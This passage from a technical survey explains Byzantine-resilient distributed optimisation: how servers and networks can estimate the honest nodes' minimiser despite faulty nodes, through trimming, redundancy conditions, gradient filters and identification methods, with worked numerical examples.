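In Algorithm 3, the nodes first agree on a starting point. In each round they broadcast only their slopes at the current w, trim them as in Algorithm 1, and take a step against the sum of the rest. Each node also keeps a record of everything it has received. The slope of a convex function never decreases as w grows, so a node that reports a slope of −2 at w = 0 and −3 at w = 0.5 must be Byzantine. The others remove it, reduce both n and f by one, and start again. Su and Vaidya show that any Byzantine node that escapes removal has sent slopes that fit some admissible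 loss, so it behaves like an honest node with different data. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on Byzantine nodes of this kind.

Keeping the whole record takes memory. Algorithms 4 and 5 do without it, but then w need not settle on one number. It only gets ever closer to the set of acceptable answers and may keep moving around inside it. Algorithm 6 is the cheapest. Each node sends its own minimiser once, takes the median of what it receives, and runs an agreement protocol on the medians. The table gives the guarantees for 100 nodes and f = 10:

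| Algorithm | What nodes send | Honest nodes sure to count if 10 are Byzantine | Honest nodes sure to count if none is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole losses | 80 of 90 | 90 of 100 |
| 3 | slopes, with a full record | 80 of 90 | 90 of 100 |
| 4 | slopes, averaging those left after trimming | 80 of 90 | 80 of 100 |
| 5 | slopes, using the midpoint of those left | 80 of 90 | 90 of 100 |
| 6 | minimisers only | 40 of 90 | 50 of 100 |

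In Algorithm 6, nodes share the minimisers of their losses instead of the full losses. A minimiser shows where a node's loss is lowest, but not how steeply it rises on either side. Without this information, the guarantee covers only about half as many nodes.

All six algorithms use Byzantine agreement or broadcast. Algorithms 3, 4 and 5 broadcast in every round, which requires many messages. *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Optimization—Part III* (Su and Vaidya, 2018) gives an algorithm in which each node sends only one message per round. The honest nodes' models become identical in the limit, and at least |H| − f weights are still no smaller than 1/(2(|H| − f)), but the algorithm assumes that the slopes of the losses are bounded and do not change too abruptly.

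The same report also covers crash faults, for which the guarantee is stronger. When nodes can only crash, the output minimises a sum in which every honest loss has full weight and each crashed node's loss has some weight between 0 and 1, depending on when it crashed. Only the influence of the faulty nodes' data is uncertain, whereas with Byzantine nodes some of the honest nodes' data may be left out.

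### Networks with missing links

The results so far assume that every node can reach every other directly. Su and Vaidya (2020) extend the weighted guarantee to networks with missing links, where each node combines trimmed messages from its neighbours with a step along its own gradient. The number of weights they can guarantee and the size of those weights depend on the network, which must at least be connected well enough for the honest nodes to reach agreement.

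Sundaram and Gharesifard studied incomplete networks with a milder fault, in which a bad node must send the same message to all its neighbours. The honest nodes' estimates end up within the range of their own minimisers. As Su and Vaidya point out, this result requires only that the weights be non-negative and add up to 1, so a single node could have all the weight.

Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization-Part II*, also allow any directed network, but they return to seeking the exact minimiser. They can do this because each node's loss in their setting is a mixture of several underlying losses, so other nodes also have information about a Byzantine node's share.

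### More than one parameter

The weighted goal can be stated for a model with any number of parameters, but Su and Vaidya prove their guarantees only for models with one parameter. Their algorithms sort the slopes, and gradients with several coordinates have no natural order.

Trimming each coordinate separately can stop gradient descent at a model that doesn't minimise any weighted average of the honest losses. Suppose there are four nodes and the model has three parameters. At the current model, the honest gradients are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the Byzantine node sends (0, 0, 0). In each coordinate the server receives one 1 and three 0s, and trimming leaves only 0s. The trimmed gradient is therefore (0, 0, 0), and gradient descent stops. But the coordinates of any weighted average of the honest gradients add up to 1, so no such average is zero. Some set of weights makes the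 average 0 in any one coordinate, but no single set does so in all three.

An algorithm that did find a weighted minimiser would still guarantee less than in one dimension, because the minimiser need no longer lie among the honest nodes' own minimisers. Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram (2023), in *The Minimizer of the Sum of Two Strongly Convex Functions*, give two losses that show this:

- h₁(x, y) = x² − xy + ½y², with its minimum at (0, 0)
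- h₂(x, y) = x² + xy + ½y² − 4x − 2y, with its minimum at (2, 0)

The sum has its minimum at (1, 1), which is not on the line between these two points. The gradients there, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), cancel. Each loss has a long, narrow valley, which runs up and to the right from (0, 0) for h₁ and up and to the left from (2, 0) for h₂. Both losses are fairly low near where the valleys cross, well above the line. Linear regression produces losses of this shape when two features are negatively correlated in one node's data and positively correlated in another's.

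Varying the weights moves the minimiser along an arc from (0, 0) through (1, 1) to (2, 0). The midpoint of the two ends, (1, 0), is not on the arc, so it minimises no weighted average of the two losses. Su and Vaidya prove that in one dimension the acceptable answers form an interval, so averaging two of them gives another acceptable answer. In two dimensions the average may not be acceptable, which is a problem for serverless algorithms because their nodes repeatedly average their models.

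*On the Set of Possible Minimizers of a Sum of Convex Functions* (Zamani, Glineur and Hendrickx, 2024) describes exactly which points can minimise a sum of any number of losses, assuming that the curvature of each loss lies between two positive numbers μ and L. If μ and L are the same for all losses, a point can be the minimiser exactly when its distance from the mean of the individual minimisers is at most (L − μ)/(L + μ) times its average distance from them. When L and μ are nearly equal, the losses are almost perfectly round bowls, and only points close to the mean qualify. As L/μ grows, the losses can curve much more in some directions than in others, the factor approaches 1, and the region of possible minimisers grows.

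Zamani and colleagues also prove a simpler bound. If all the individual minimisers lie in a ball of radius 1, the minimiser of the sum is at most ½(√κ + 1/√κ) from the ball's centre, where κ = L/μ. For κ = 100 this is 5.05, while an earlier bound allowed 11. The new bound is tight. It also covers weighted averages, because it does not depend on the number of losses, and giving one loss a weight of 2/5 is the same as counting it twice among five. Without an upper limit on curvature, there is no bound in two or more dimensions. Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram avoid this case by limiting the size of the gradients at the minimiser.

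Kuwaranancharoen, Xin and Sundaram (2024), in *Scalable Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions Despite Byzantine Adversaries*, give up on the weights and aim for a region. They want the honest nodes' models to converge to a bounded set that contains the honest minimiser, without assuming anything about how the data arise. Each node starts by minimising its own loss. It then keeps two vectors, its current model and an *auxiliary point*, which is a rough estimate of where the honest minimisers lie. In each round a node does the following:

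1. It drops up to f of the models it received, choosing those farthest from its auxiliary point, but never one that is closer than its own.
2. It drops models with an extreme value in any coordinate.
3. It averages the rest and takes a step along its own gradient.
4. It updates the auxiliary point by trimming and averaging its neighbours' auxiliary points.

The earlier version, *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions*, required the nodes to compute the auxiliary point before they started, which was awkward because the protocol for computing it converges only in the limit.

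Kuwaranancharoen and colleagues also analyse a variant that skips the coordinate filter in step 2. It works on much sparser networks, but it no longer guarantees that the honest nodes end up with the same model.

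## When the exact minimiser can be recovered

The weighted goal covers all admissible losses, but the answer is less precise. In 2020, Gupta and Vaidya instead kept the honest minimiser as the goal and worked out which losses allow a trusted server to find it, for models with any number of parameters.

The condition is a kind of redundancy, which a small sensor network can illustrate. An object is at the point (3, 5) on a map. Four sensors each measure one combination of the two coordinates, without error. A sensor's loss at a candidate point (x, y) is the squared difference between its combination evaluated at (x, y) and its reading.

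| Sensor | What it measures | Reading | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 3 | (x − 3)² |
| 2 | y | 5 | (y − 5)² |
| 3 | x + y | 8 | (x + y − 8)² |
| 4 | x − y | −2 | (x − y + 2)² |

No sensor can locate the object alone. Sensor 1's loss is zero everywhere on the line x = 3. But any two of the four lines cross only at (3, 5), so any two sensors can locate the object together. Suppose sensor 4 is Byzantine and reports 0. At least three sensors are guaranteed to be honest, so at least three lines must meet at the true position. The lines of sensors 1, 2 and 3 still meet at (3, 5), and no other three lines share a point, so the server recovers the exact position.

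In general, the losses satisfy *2f-redundancy* if the total loss of any n − 2f honest nodes has the same minimisers as the total loss of all honest nodes. The number is n − 2f because the server can only count on n − f nodes being honest, so it looks for n − f consistent reports. Up to f of those may come from Byzantine nodes, which leaves at least n − 2f honest ones (two, with four sensors and f = 1).

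### Why redundancy is necessary

Gupta and Vaidya prove that an algorithm can always return the honest minimiser if and only if the losses satisfy 2f-redundancy. They assume that n > 2f, that the losses are convex and differentiable, and that the total loss of every group of nodes has a minimiser.

Exactness requires redundancy. Suppose the server receives a complete loss function from every node, and compare two runs. In the first, all nodes are honest. In the second, node i is Byzantine but reports the same loss as in the first. The server can't tell these runs apart, so it returns the same model w in both. If the algorithm is exact, w minimises both the total of all n losses and the total without node i's loss. Both totals have zero gradient at w, so the gradient of node i's loss is also zero there. Because that loss is convex, w minimises it.

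The same comparison works for every node, so w has to minimise each node's loss. In the running example, w would have to equal 4, 5, 7, 8 and 11 at once.

A minimiser common to all the losses is still not enough. Suppose that sensors 1 and 2 both measure x, and sensors 3 and 4 both measure y. The true readings are 3, 3, 5 and 5, and all four losses are zero at (3, 5). When the server receives 3, 3, 5 and 9, the object is at (3, 5) if sensor 4 is faulty and at (3, 9) if sensor 3 is. The general proof has the same structure. If some n − 2f honest nodes share a minimiser that does not minimise the losses of the other f honest nodes, f Byzantine nodes can report losses whose only minimum is at that point. The server then can't tell which of these two groups of f nodes is Byzantine.

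Liu and Vaidya (2024), in *Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy*, restate the condition as requiring that the nodes' losses have a common minimiser and that, for any point that is not one, there are at least 2f + 1 nodes whose losses it does not minimise. The four sensors in the table pass this test, since every wrong point lies on at most one line and so at least three sensors rule it out. The test fails when two sensors measure x and two measure y, because only two rule out (3, 9).

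The restatement also gives a voting rule. Only the Byzantine nodes, of which there are at most f, can reject a common minimiser, but at least f + 1 honest nodes reject any other point. The server can therefore keep exactly the points that at most f nodes reject.

### Algorithms that find it

Gupta and Vaidya prove that redundancy is sufficient by describing a search that finds an exact minimiser. The server collects all n loss functions and looks for a group of n − f nodes and a single point that minimises the total loss of every n − 2f nodes in that group. By redundancy, any n − f honest nodes form such a group, so the search always succeeds. The group it finds contains at least n − 2f honest nodes, so the point minimises the total loss of n − 2f honest nodes and, by redundancy, of all honest nodes. This half of the proof needs neither convexity nor differentiability. The server does not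 need to identify the Byzantine nodes, and the group may include some whose reported losses satisfy the search condition.

With 100 nodes and f = 10, there are about 17 trillion groups of 90 to check, each with trillions of subgroups. A second algorithm from the same paper avoids checking the subgroups when the losses are never negative. The server shifts each reported loss so that its minimum is 0, then finds the lowest possible total loss for every group of n − f nodes. It picks the group with the lowest total and outputs a point that attains it. When sensor 4 reports 0, the lowest total is 0 for sensors 1, 2 and 3, and 4/3, 2/3 and 2/3 for the other groups of three. Under redundancy the chosen group's total is always 0, so the output minimises the loss of every honest node in that group, of which there are at least n − 2f.

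Neither search is practical for large networks. Gradient descent with *comparative gradient clipping* needs less computation. The server shortens the f longest gradients to the length of the next longest, then sums them all. At least one of the f + 1 longest gradients is honest, so after clipping no Byzantine gradient is longer than the longest honest one. Under redundancy, all honest gradients shrink to zero as the model approaches the common minimiser, and the attacker's influence shrinks with them. The running example lacks redundancy. The honest gradients at the honest minimiser, 6, are 2, 1, −1 and −2, so an attacker can keep pushing the model away from 6 for as long as the algorithm runs.

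The method tolerates fewer Byzantine nodes than the searches, which work whenever honest nodes are in the majority. In *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression* (2019), the same researchers prove that the method converges to the exact minimiser if f/n is below 1/(1 + 2κ), where κ ≥ 1 is a ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the losses. Fewer than a third of the nodes may be Byzantine at best, and fewer than one in 21 if κ = 10.

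### Which losses are redundant

Redundancy is defined in terms of total losses, but it also implies that each honest node's gradient is zero at the honest minimiser. If two groups of n − 2f honest nodes differ in a single member, both groups' total losses have zero gradient at the honest minimiser, so the two nodes that differ must have the same gradient there. This holds for any pair, so all honest gradients are equal at that point. They also sum to zero, so each of them is zero.

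If the condition holds and every honest loss has a single minimiser, all these minimisers coincide, and any honest node could find the answer without help. Exact recovery is therefore interesting only when individual nodes can't find the minimiser alone, as with the sensors. Gupta and Vaidya illustrate collaborative optimisation with robots choosing a meeting place that minimises their total travel. Each robot's loss is lowest at its current position, so the condition holds only if the robots are already in the same place.

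Identical losses are the trivial case, and the sensors are a more useful one. Control theorists had already proved a version of the result for sensors with linear measurements, showing that a system can compute its state despite f faulty sensors if and only if every set of n − 2f sensors determines it. Gupta and Vaidya point out a similarity to error-correcting codes, which store a message in n symbols and can correct f wrong ones if every two codewords differ in at least 2f + 1 places. The four readings behave like such a code for the two coordinates.

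Exact recovery depends on perfect readings. With a small error in every reading, three lines will usually not meet at a single point, so the server's search finds nothing even when all the sensors are honest. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) calls 2f-redundancy an ideal property that only noise-free systems can have.

### Giving several nodes the same data

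If one organisation owns all the data and distributes only the computation, it can create redundancy on purpose. *Gradient coding* began as a way to cope with slow machines. Several nodes compute the gradient of the same samples, so the server needn't wait for all of them. Liu describes later systems that use this redundancy to handle Byzantine nodes. In one of them, DRACO, the server assigns each sample to r nodes on average, the nodes send coded gradients, and the server decodes them and identifies the faulty messages. This tolerates up to (r − 1)/2 Byzantine nodes.

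The simplest code is repetition. If three nodes hold the same batch of samples and one of them sends a wrong gradient, a majority vote recovers the correct one. Tolerating f Byzantine nodes takes 2f + 1 copies of each batch, so with ten Byzantine nodes every gradient must be computed 21 times. The 2f + 1 nodes that hold a given batch satisfy 2f-redundancy because their losses are identical.

Replication even recovers the pooled minimiser, since honest nodes hold a copy of every sample that a Byzantine node holds. This does not contradict the earlier impossibility proofs, in which no other node holds a Byzantine node's data.

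Researchers have reduced the extra computation that replication requires. Liu lists DETOX, which combines replication with robust aggregation, and a scheme by Gupta and Vaidya in which the server checks for faults only in randomly chosen rounds. If the same nodes stay Byzantine throughout, the server removes each one when it catches it, and the designer can make the extra computation as small as they like. These methods need several nodes to process the same data, so they don't work for hospitals that refuse to share their patients' records.

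### Models that fit all the data

Redundancy can also come from the model. A large neural network may have enough parameters to fit every training sample, so that a single set of parameters minimises every honest node's loss. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that training can converge to an exact optimum when the honest nodes' data differ only mildly or the model is this large.

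If the server's aggregation rule keeps its expected squared error below c · δ · ρ², the error vanishes when all honest gradients go to zero together, because ρ then goes to zero too. Here δ is the fraction of Byzantine nodes, ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between any two honest messages, and c is a constant.

Even when a model can fit all the data, some attackers can still prevent exact recovery. Suppose three sensors measure x, x and y. A model with two parameters fits the readings 3, 3 and 5, but it fits 3, 3 and 9 equally well, so a false reading of y would go undetected. Large models can have the same problem if only one honest node holds examples of some kind, such as a rare disease. A Byzantine node can claim to hold the same kind of example with different labels, and the other nodes have no data to show which labels are correct. Limits on how much honest gradients differ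 exclude such cases.

### Samples from one distribution

If all honest nodes draw their samples from the same distribution, their losses are trivially redundant when each node's loss is the expected loss over that distribution, because the losses are then identical. Using the expected loss amounts to giving each node infinitely many samples, and redundancy need not hold when the losses are computed from finitely many. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) states that redundancy holds trivially for nodes with the same distribution. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* also says that it holds, but defines a node's loss as the expected loss.

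In empirical risk minimisation, each node has a different finite sample. Suppose five nodes, one of them Byzantine, estimate a mean from 10,000 samples each, and the standard deviation of the data is 10. Each honest node's mean is typically off by 10/√10,000 = 0.1, and the average over three honest nodes typically differs from the average over all four by about 0.03. Four times as much data would halve this gap, but for measurements on a continuous scale the probability that it is exactly zero is zero.

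With ordinary data, the redundancy condition almost always fails, so no algorithm can guarantee the honest minimiser. Because it often fails only by a small margin, an approximate version is more useful in practice.

### Identifying and excluding the faulty nodes

If the honest nodes could identify the Byzantine nodes, they could ignore them and minimise the average of the remaining losses, whether or not those losses are redundant.

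The server can identify a node that contradicts itself or sends absurd values, but not one that behaves like an honest node. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a *mimic attack*, in which the Byzantine nodes copy everything that one honest node sends. If node 5 in the running example copies node 4, the server receives the means 4, 5, 7, 8 and 8. Dropping one 8 gives 6, which is correct if node 5 is Byzantine, but the correct answer is 6.4 if nodes 4 and 5 are both honest and have the same mean.

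Copying can also greatly reduce accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on 25 nodes, five of them mimics. When the nodes held different kinds of data, plain averaging still reached 93% accuracy, but the coordinate-wise median reached 64% and Krum, which picks the one gradient closest to its nearest neighbours, reached 37%. With similar data at every node, all the rules stayed at 90% or above.

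Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, nevertheless report exact convergence through identification. Their method, DRSGD-ByMI, is for networks without a server and has three phases:

1. **Warm-up.** The nodes run an existing robust algorithm until the honest nodes hold nearly the same model.
2. **Detection.** Each node computes two gradients on separate halves of a set of samples and sends both to its neighbours. Every node scores each neighbour and cuts its incoming links from those with high scores.
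3. **Optimisation.** The nodes run ordinary stochastic gradient descent over the remaining links, with a correction for the fact that some links now run in only one direction.

To score a neighbour, a node first makes a robust estimate of the average gradient. It then subtracts this estimate from both of the neighbour's gradients and multiplies the two differences. Suppose the estimate is 3. An honest neighbour might send 3.2 and 2.9, which differ from 3 only by sampling noise, and its score is 0.2 · (−0.1) = −0.02. A neighbour with false data might send 5 and 5.1, and its score is 2 · 2.1 = 4.2. (For vectors, the score is an inner product.)

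Honest neighbours' scores are about as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of neighbours with scores below −r estimates how many honest neighbours have scores above r. The node uses this estimate to choose a cut-off that produces few false accusations. A false accusation does limited harm, because an honest node that loses one link can still contribute through others.

The method is consistent with the impossibility theorem because its guarantee rests on assumptions that are not part of the theorem. Zhang and colleagues assume that all honest nodes draw their data from one distribution, that each Byzantine node's data come from a different one, and that a Byzantine node's expected gradient differs from the honest one by more than the sampling error in the honest gradients. The Byzantine node in the impossibility proof violates the last of these assumptions. In the four-clinic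 example, clinic 4's invented data have a mean of 1, and honest clinic 1's data have a mean of −1. Clinic 4 stands out no more than clinic 1, so the guarantee does not apply.

The guarantee is also weaker than exact recovery. Detection succeeds only with high probability, whereas the impossibility theorem is about algorithms that always succeed. The losses need not be convex, so Zhang and colleagues prove convergence only to a point where the gradient of the honest nodes' average loss is zero, which need not be the minimiser. The method also tests the nodes only once, and its assumptions exclude a Byzantine node that sends honest gradients until detection is over and then sends false ones.

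Their experiments are consistent with this. In a regression with 150 nodes, a fifth of them Byzantine, the method found nearly all the Byzantine nodes when their data differed clearly from the honest data. When the two kinds of data were similar, it missed more Byzantine nodes and the error grew.

On image data the gains were sometimes large. In one attack on a digit classifier's training, Byzantine nodes sent the negative of the honest nodes' average gradient. Accuracy at the honest nodes was 10.9% with a robust rule called IOS alone, and 97.4% when IOS served only as the warm-up for DRSGD-ByMI. However, each node had the same mix of images, and none of the three attacks on image data imitated an honest node.

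### Networks without a server

If every node can reach every other and n > 3f, the nodes can run any of the server's algorithms by using Byzantine broadcast, so 2f-redundancy is still enough. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (Gupta, Doan and Vaidya, 2020) gives a simpler method that does not need Byzantine broadcast. Each node starts at a minimiser of its own loss and sends this estimate to the others. In every round it ignores the f estimates farthest from its own, moves towards the rest, and then moves to the nearest point that minimises its own loss. Sensor 1, for example, would always stay on the line x = 3. The last step never takes an honest node farther from the common minimiser, because the common minimiser also minimises that node's loss.

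With f Byzantine nodes among n, the honest nodes' distance from the exact minimiser shrinks by at least a constant factor per round if f/(n − f) < (√(1 + 1/κ) − 1)². Here κ is the ratio of the largest curvature of any honest loss to the smallest curvature of their average. In the best case, κ = 1, this condition allows about one Byzantine node in seven. With κ = 10, it requires at least 421 nodes to tolerate one Byzantine node.

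For networks where some nodes are not directly linked, Liu and Vaidya have the nodes exchange sets of minimisers. Each node starts with the minimisers of its own loss and deletes a point when more than f neighbours send sets that lack it. At least one of those neighbours must be honest, so no node ever deletes a common minimiser. The wrong points all disappear eventually if the network is well enough connected, meaning that whenever the honest nodes are split into two groups and one group has more than f members, some node in the other group hears from at least f + 1 of them.

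If nodes can relay messages and store more than one set, the network must instead remain connected after the removal of any 2f nodes. Each node can then send its set along 2f + 1 separate routes, and the receiver can trust a set if the same version arrives by f + 1 of them. Six nodes that are all linked to one another can therefore tolerate two Byzantine nodes among them, although Byzantine agreement without signatures would need seven nodes. Six are enough here because redundancy lets each honest node work out the same set of minimisers for itself, even if the Byzantine nodes send each of them something different.

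When the network has fewer links, the losses have to be more redundant. Liu and Vaidya define a version of the condition for any network, in which every group of honest nodes that Byzantine nodes could effectively cut off from the rest must be able to find the minimiser alone. The requirement also rises if messages can take arbitrarily long, because a node can't wait for the f slowest senders, who may all be honest. At least 3f + 1 nodes must then rule out each wrong point, instead of 2f + 1.

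## How close to the honest minimiser an algorithm can get

When 2f-redundancy fails only slightly, all large groups of honest nodes have nearly the same minimiser, so a server should still be able to find a model close to it. In *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya formalise this with two definitions, one for the server's answer and one for the data.

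An algorithm is *(f, ε)-resilient* if, despite up to f Byzantine nodes, its output is within ε of a minimiser of the total loss of each group of n − f honest nodes. If exactly f nodes are Byzantine, there is only one such group, and its minimiser is the honest minimiser. If fewer are, there are several groups, and the output has to be close to a minimiser for each of them. The server doesn't know how many nodes are Byzantine, so it can't rule out any of the groups. When all five nodes of the running example are honest and f = 1, the minimisers for the groups of four range from 6 to 7.75. The best output is the midpoint, 6.875, so no algorithm can achieve an ε below 0.875 on these data.

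The losses satisfy *(2f, ε)-redundancy* if the minimiser of any group of n − f nodes is at most ε away from the minimiser of any subgroup of at least n − 2f of them. If either has several minimisers, each minimiser of one must be within ε of some minimiser of the other. Setting ε = 0 gives 2f-redundancy, and a larger ε allows more varied data.

Formally, the definition covers all n nodes, including the true losses of the Byzantine ones. The guarantees below use only groups of honest nodes, so the examples calculate ε from honest data alone. In the running example, the honest means are 4, 5, 7 and 8, which average 6. Leaving out one node changes the average to 5.33, 5.67, 6.33 or 6.67. The largest change is 2/3, so ε = 2/3.

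### Why the error can't fall below ε

Suppose three honest nodes have data means of −1, 0 and 1, and a Byzantine node reports −2. The honest minimiser is 0. But the server would receive the same four numbers if the honest nodes held −2, −1 and 0 and the Byzantine node reported 1, and then the honest minimiser would be −1. Any output is therefore at least 1/2 away from the honest minimiser in one of the two cases.

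The redundancy parameter ε of the honest data is also 1/2, because the average of −1, 0 and 1 is 0 and the averages of the pairs are −1/2, 0 and 1/2.

The attacker chose −2 to produce this match. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya prove in the same way that no deterministic algorithm can be (f, ε)-resilient unless the losses satisfy (2f, ε)-redundancy. The attacker finds the honest subgroup whose minimiser is farthest from the honest minimiser. Here that can be the pair −1 and 0, with a minimiser of −1/2. It then reports a loss that, added to the subgroup's losses, moves the minimiser the same distance again, to −1. The two possible answers are now 2ε apart, with the subgroup's original minimiser halfway between them. In the running example, node 5 would claim a mean of 2.67. The honest minimiser could then be 6 or 4.67, and the server can do no better than output 5.33.

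The proof lets the server see every reported loss function in full, so more communication would not help.

Redundancy doesn't help if half the nodes may be Byzantine. Suppose five of ten nodes are honest and have the loss ½(w − 4)², while the other five report ½(w − 1004)². The honest losses are identical, so ε = 0. But the server can't tell which half is honest, so any output misses one of the two possible answers by at least 500, and the attacker can make this error arbitrarily large by replacing 1004 with a larger number. All guarantees of this kind therefore require f < n/2.

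### A search that gets within 2ε

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya also give an algorithm that is (f, 2ε)-resilient whenever the losses satisfy (2f, ε)-redundancy:

1. Every node sends its whole loss function to the server.
2. For each group of n − f nodes, the server finds a minimiser of the group's total loss. It then measures how far this point is from the minimisers of each subgroup of n − 2f nodes, and records the largest distance as the group's score.
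3. The server outputs the minimiser of the group with the lowest score.

Because of redundancy, a group of honest nodes has a score of at most ε, so the winning group does too. The winning group may contain Byzantine nodes, but it shares at least n − 2f nodes with the honest group. The minimiser of these shared nodes is within ε of each group's minimiser, so the two groups' minimisers are at most 2ε apart.

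The proof requires only that every group of honest nodes has a minimiser and that its set of minimisers is closed, so the losses need not be convex or differentiable. If node 5 in the running example reports a mean of 476, every group that includes it has a very high score, and the server outputs 6, the honest minimiser.

The algorithm requires a lot of computation. With ten nodes and f = 3, the server has to solve 330 optimisation problems, one for each of the 120 groups of seven and 210 groups of four. With 20 nodes and f = 5, it has to solve about 200,000. For a neural network, each would be a complete training run. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya present the algorithm only as a proof that 2ε is achievable.

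### Between ε and 2ε

The lower limit on the error is ε, and the search guarantees an error of at most 2ε. Liu describes the redundancy condition as necessary and sufficient, which leaves out this factor of two.

The search can be wrong by 2ε. If the nodes report −2, −1, 0 and 1, the groups {−1, 0, 1} and {−2, −1, 0} both score 1/2, and the other two groups score 5/6. If the server breaks the tie in favour of {−2, −1, 0}, it outputs −1, which is 1 away from the honest minimiser. The attacker can avoid relying on the tie-break by reporting −1.99 instead of −2, which lowers its group's score to 0.498 and makes the server output −0.997.

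The server made a poor choice here because it picked one of two plausible answers instead of the point between them. Cambus and Melnyk (2023), in *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols*, apply the idea of a compromise to the average of vectors, which is the minimiser when the losses are squared distances. Any group of n − f nodes might be the honest one, so they average every such group and take the centre of the smallest ball that contains all these averages. This point has the smallest worst-case distance to them. For −2, −1, 0 and 1 the centre is −1/2, and the error is 1/2.

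Cambus and Melnyk then rate an algorithm by its error divided by the radius of this ball. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) explains that it would be unfair to blame the algorithm for a large absolute error. When the ball is large, the server can't tell whether the Byzantine nodes sent extreme vectors or the honest nodes hold very different data.

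An algorithm with a perfect rating can still give a very poor answer. If node 5 claims a mean of 476, one group of four averages 6 and the other four groups average from 123 to 124. The centre of the ball is then 65, while the trimmed mean is 6.67. Cambus and colleagues therefore also require a *validity condition*, such as keeping the output within the range of the honest vectors in every coordinate.

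If the designer knows ε, redundancy gives another way to handle such reports. The server can discard every group whose score is above ε and output the centre of the smallest ball that contains the minimisers of the remaining groups. Suppose each group has only one minimiser. Any two remaining groups share at least n − 2f nodes, so their minimisers are at most 2ε apart. With one parameter, the centre is then at most ε from all of them, including the honest minimiser, which matches the lower limit. With more parameters, Jung's theorem from geometry limits the distance to √2 · ε. This method must still search through all the groups.

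### Dropping the longest gradients

Practical methods use gradient descent with a *gradient filter*, a robust aggregation rule for gradients. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya show that the model ends up within a distance D of the honest minimiser if, whenever it is at least D away, the filtered gradient points away from the minimiser by some fixed margin, so that a small step against it moves the model closer. The step sizes must also shrink, but slowly enough that their sum grows without limit, and the server must keep the model within a bounded region.

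The *comparative gradient elimination* filter satisfies this condition. The server sorts the gradients by length, drops the f longest, and adds up the rest. Comparative gradient clipping instead shortens the longest gradients and keeps them. Liu gives the running time of both filters as proportional to n(log n + d), compared with n²d for Krum.

The error limit depends on two constants. The *smoothness constant* μ limits how fast an honest node's gradient can change: if the model moves by some distance, the gradient changes by at most μ times that distance. The *strong-convexity constant* γ is a lower limit on the curvature of the average loss of any n − f honest nodes. It is never larger than μ. (This μ is an upper limit on curvature, unlike the μ in Zamani and colleagues' bound.)

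If the losses satisfy (2f, ε)-redundancy, the model ends up within

4μfε/(αγ), where α = 1 − (f/n)(1 + 2μ/γ),

of the honest minimiser, provided that α is positive. The proof compares two forces when the model is a distance D from the honest minimiser:

- The n − f honest gradients together pull the model back with a strength of at least γ(n − f)D.
- No honest gradient is longer than 2nμε + μD. Redundancy limits its length at the minimiser itself to 2nμε, and smoothness allows it to grow by μD on the way to the current model.
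- The filter keeps at most f Byzantine gradients. For each one it keeps, it drops an honest gradient that is at least as long. The attack therefore weakens the pull by at most 2f(2nμε + μD).

The pull is stronger than the attack whenever D is larger than the limit above.

For ten nodes, the formula gives these limits:

| Byzantine nodes | μ = γ | μ = 2γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7ε | 16ε |
| 2 | 20ε | no guarantee |
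| 3 | 120ε | no guarantee |

Even when μ = γ, the filter works only if fewer than a third of the nodes are Byzantine, whereas the search tolerates any minority. The filter's limit also grows with the size of the system. With ten Byzantine nodes among 100, it is 57ε, ten times as large as with one among ten.

The limit can be loose. In the running example, with n = 5, f = 1 and μ = γ, it is 10ε, or 6.67, but the largest error node 5 can cause is 2, or 3ε. Node 5 does the most damage by sending a gradient that points the wrong way and is slightly shorter than the longest honest one, so that the filter drops the honest one. At w = 7.9, the honest gradients are 3.9, 2.9, 0.9 and −0.1. If node 5 sends −3.89, the server drops 3.9 and the rest add up to −0.19, so the model moves up. This works until the model reaches 8. Pushing in the other direction, node 5 can move the model down to 4, where the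 error is also 2. These errors are three times as large as the trimmed mean's.

### The trimmed mean

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya also analyse the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, but only under a further assumption. At every model, the gradients of any two honest nodes may differ by at most λ times the length of the longer one, and λ must be smaller than γ/(μ√d). The error is then at most

2√d · nμλε/(γ − √d · μλ).

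The limit does not depend on f, but the condition on λ becomes stricter as the number of parameters d grows. For a network with 431,080 parameters, λ would have to be below 0.0015, even if μ = γ.

The assumption nearly removes the problem. Since γ is at most μ, λ has to be below 1. Unless all the honest gradients are zero, each then differs from the longest one by less than the longest one's length, so each points at least partly in the longest one's direction and they can't add up to zero. They do add up to zero at the honest minimiser, so each of them must be zero there. If the losses are convex, the honest nodes therefore share a minimiser, as they do under exact redundancy. The theorem does not cover the running example, where the honest gradients at 6 are 2, 1, −1 and −2.

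A direct argument gives a much better guarantee for squared losses with one parameter. At most, f Byzantine nodes can shift the trimmed mean up to the average of the n − 2f largest honest means, or down to the average of the n − 2f smallest. Both are averages of n − 2f honest nodes, so by redundancy they are at most ε from the honest minimiser. The trimmed mean therefore reaches the lower limit without a search or knowledge of ε. In the running example it stays between 5.33 and 6.67, as calculated earlier.

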